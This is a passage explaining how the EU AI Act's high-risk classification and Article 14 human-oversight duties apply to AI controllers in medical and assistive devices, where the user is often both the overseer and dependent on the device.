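The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. An implanted decoder meets both conditions. Many external prosthetic hands and powered wheelchairs are in the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers can usually certify themselves. A learned controller in one of them may therefore not count as high-risk, even though it could injure someone. The class of an exoskeleton depends on its medical purpose.

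A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 will then require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise signs of malfunction, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

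### When the overseer depends on the device

These duties are easiest to apply when the overseer and the patient are different people, as when a nurse watches a ventilator. With an assistive device, the overseer is often the user. T15 can recognise a wrong sentence when he reads it, but someone wearing an exoskeleton cannot see its estimate of gait phase and may learn of an error only when the device applies torque at the wrong moment.

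A user who recognises an error also needs to be able to act on it. T15 can do so with his eye tracker, but switching off the speech decoder takes away his fastest way of communicating, a loss that a nurse would not face. A user in that position may put up with a faulty device for longer than an independent overseer would.

Dependence can also weaken the user's ability to take over. The FDA warns of skill degradation, in which people lose the ability to do tasks they leave to automation. Someone whose robot arm does most tasks by itself may get little practice with the joystick, so a handover that worked in the first month could fail a year later.

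Another person could share the oversight. A clinician could review logs for signs of drift, but could not react in time to a badly timed push from an exoskeleton. A caregiver at home could react to some faults, but might not notice a wrong word from a communication device. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this duty does not apply to private users. A person living at home would then rely largely on the safeguards the manufacturer had built in.

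The right arrangement can also change while the device stays the same. If T15's ALS left him unable to use the eye tracker, a permission for unsupervised use that made sense on day 281 would need to be reconsidered.
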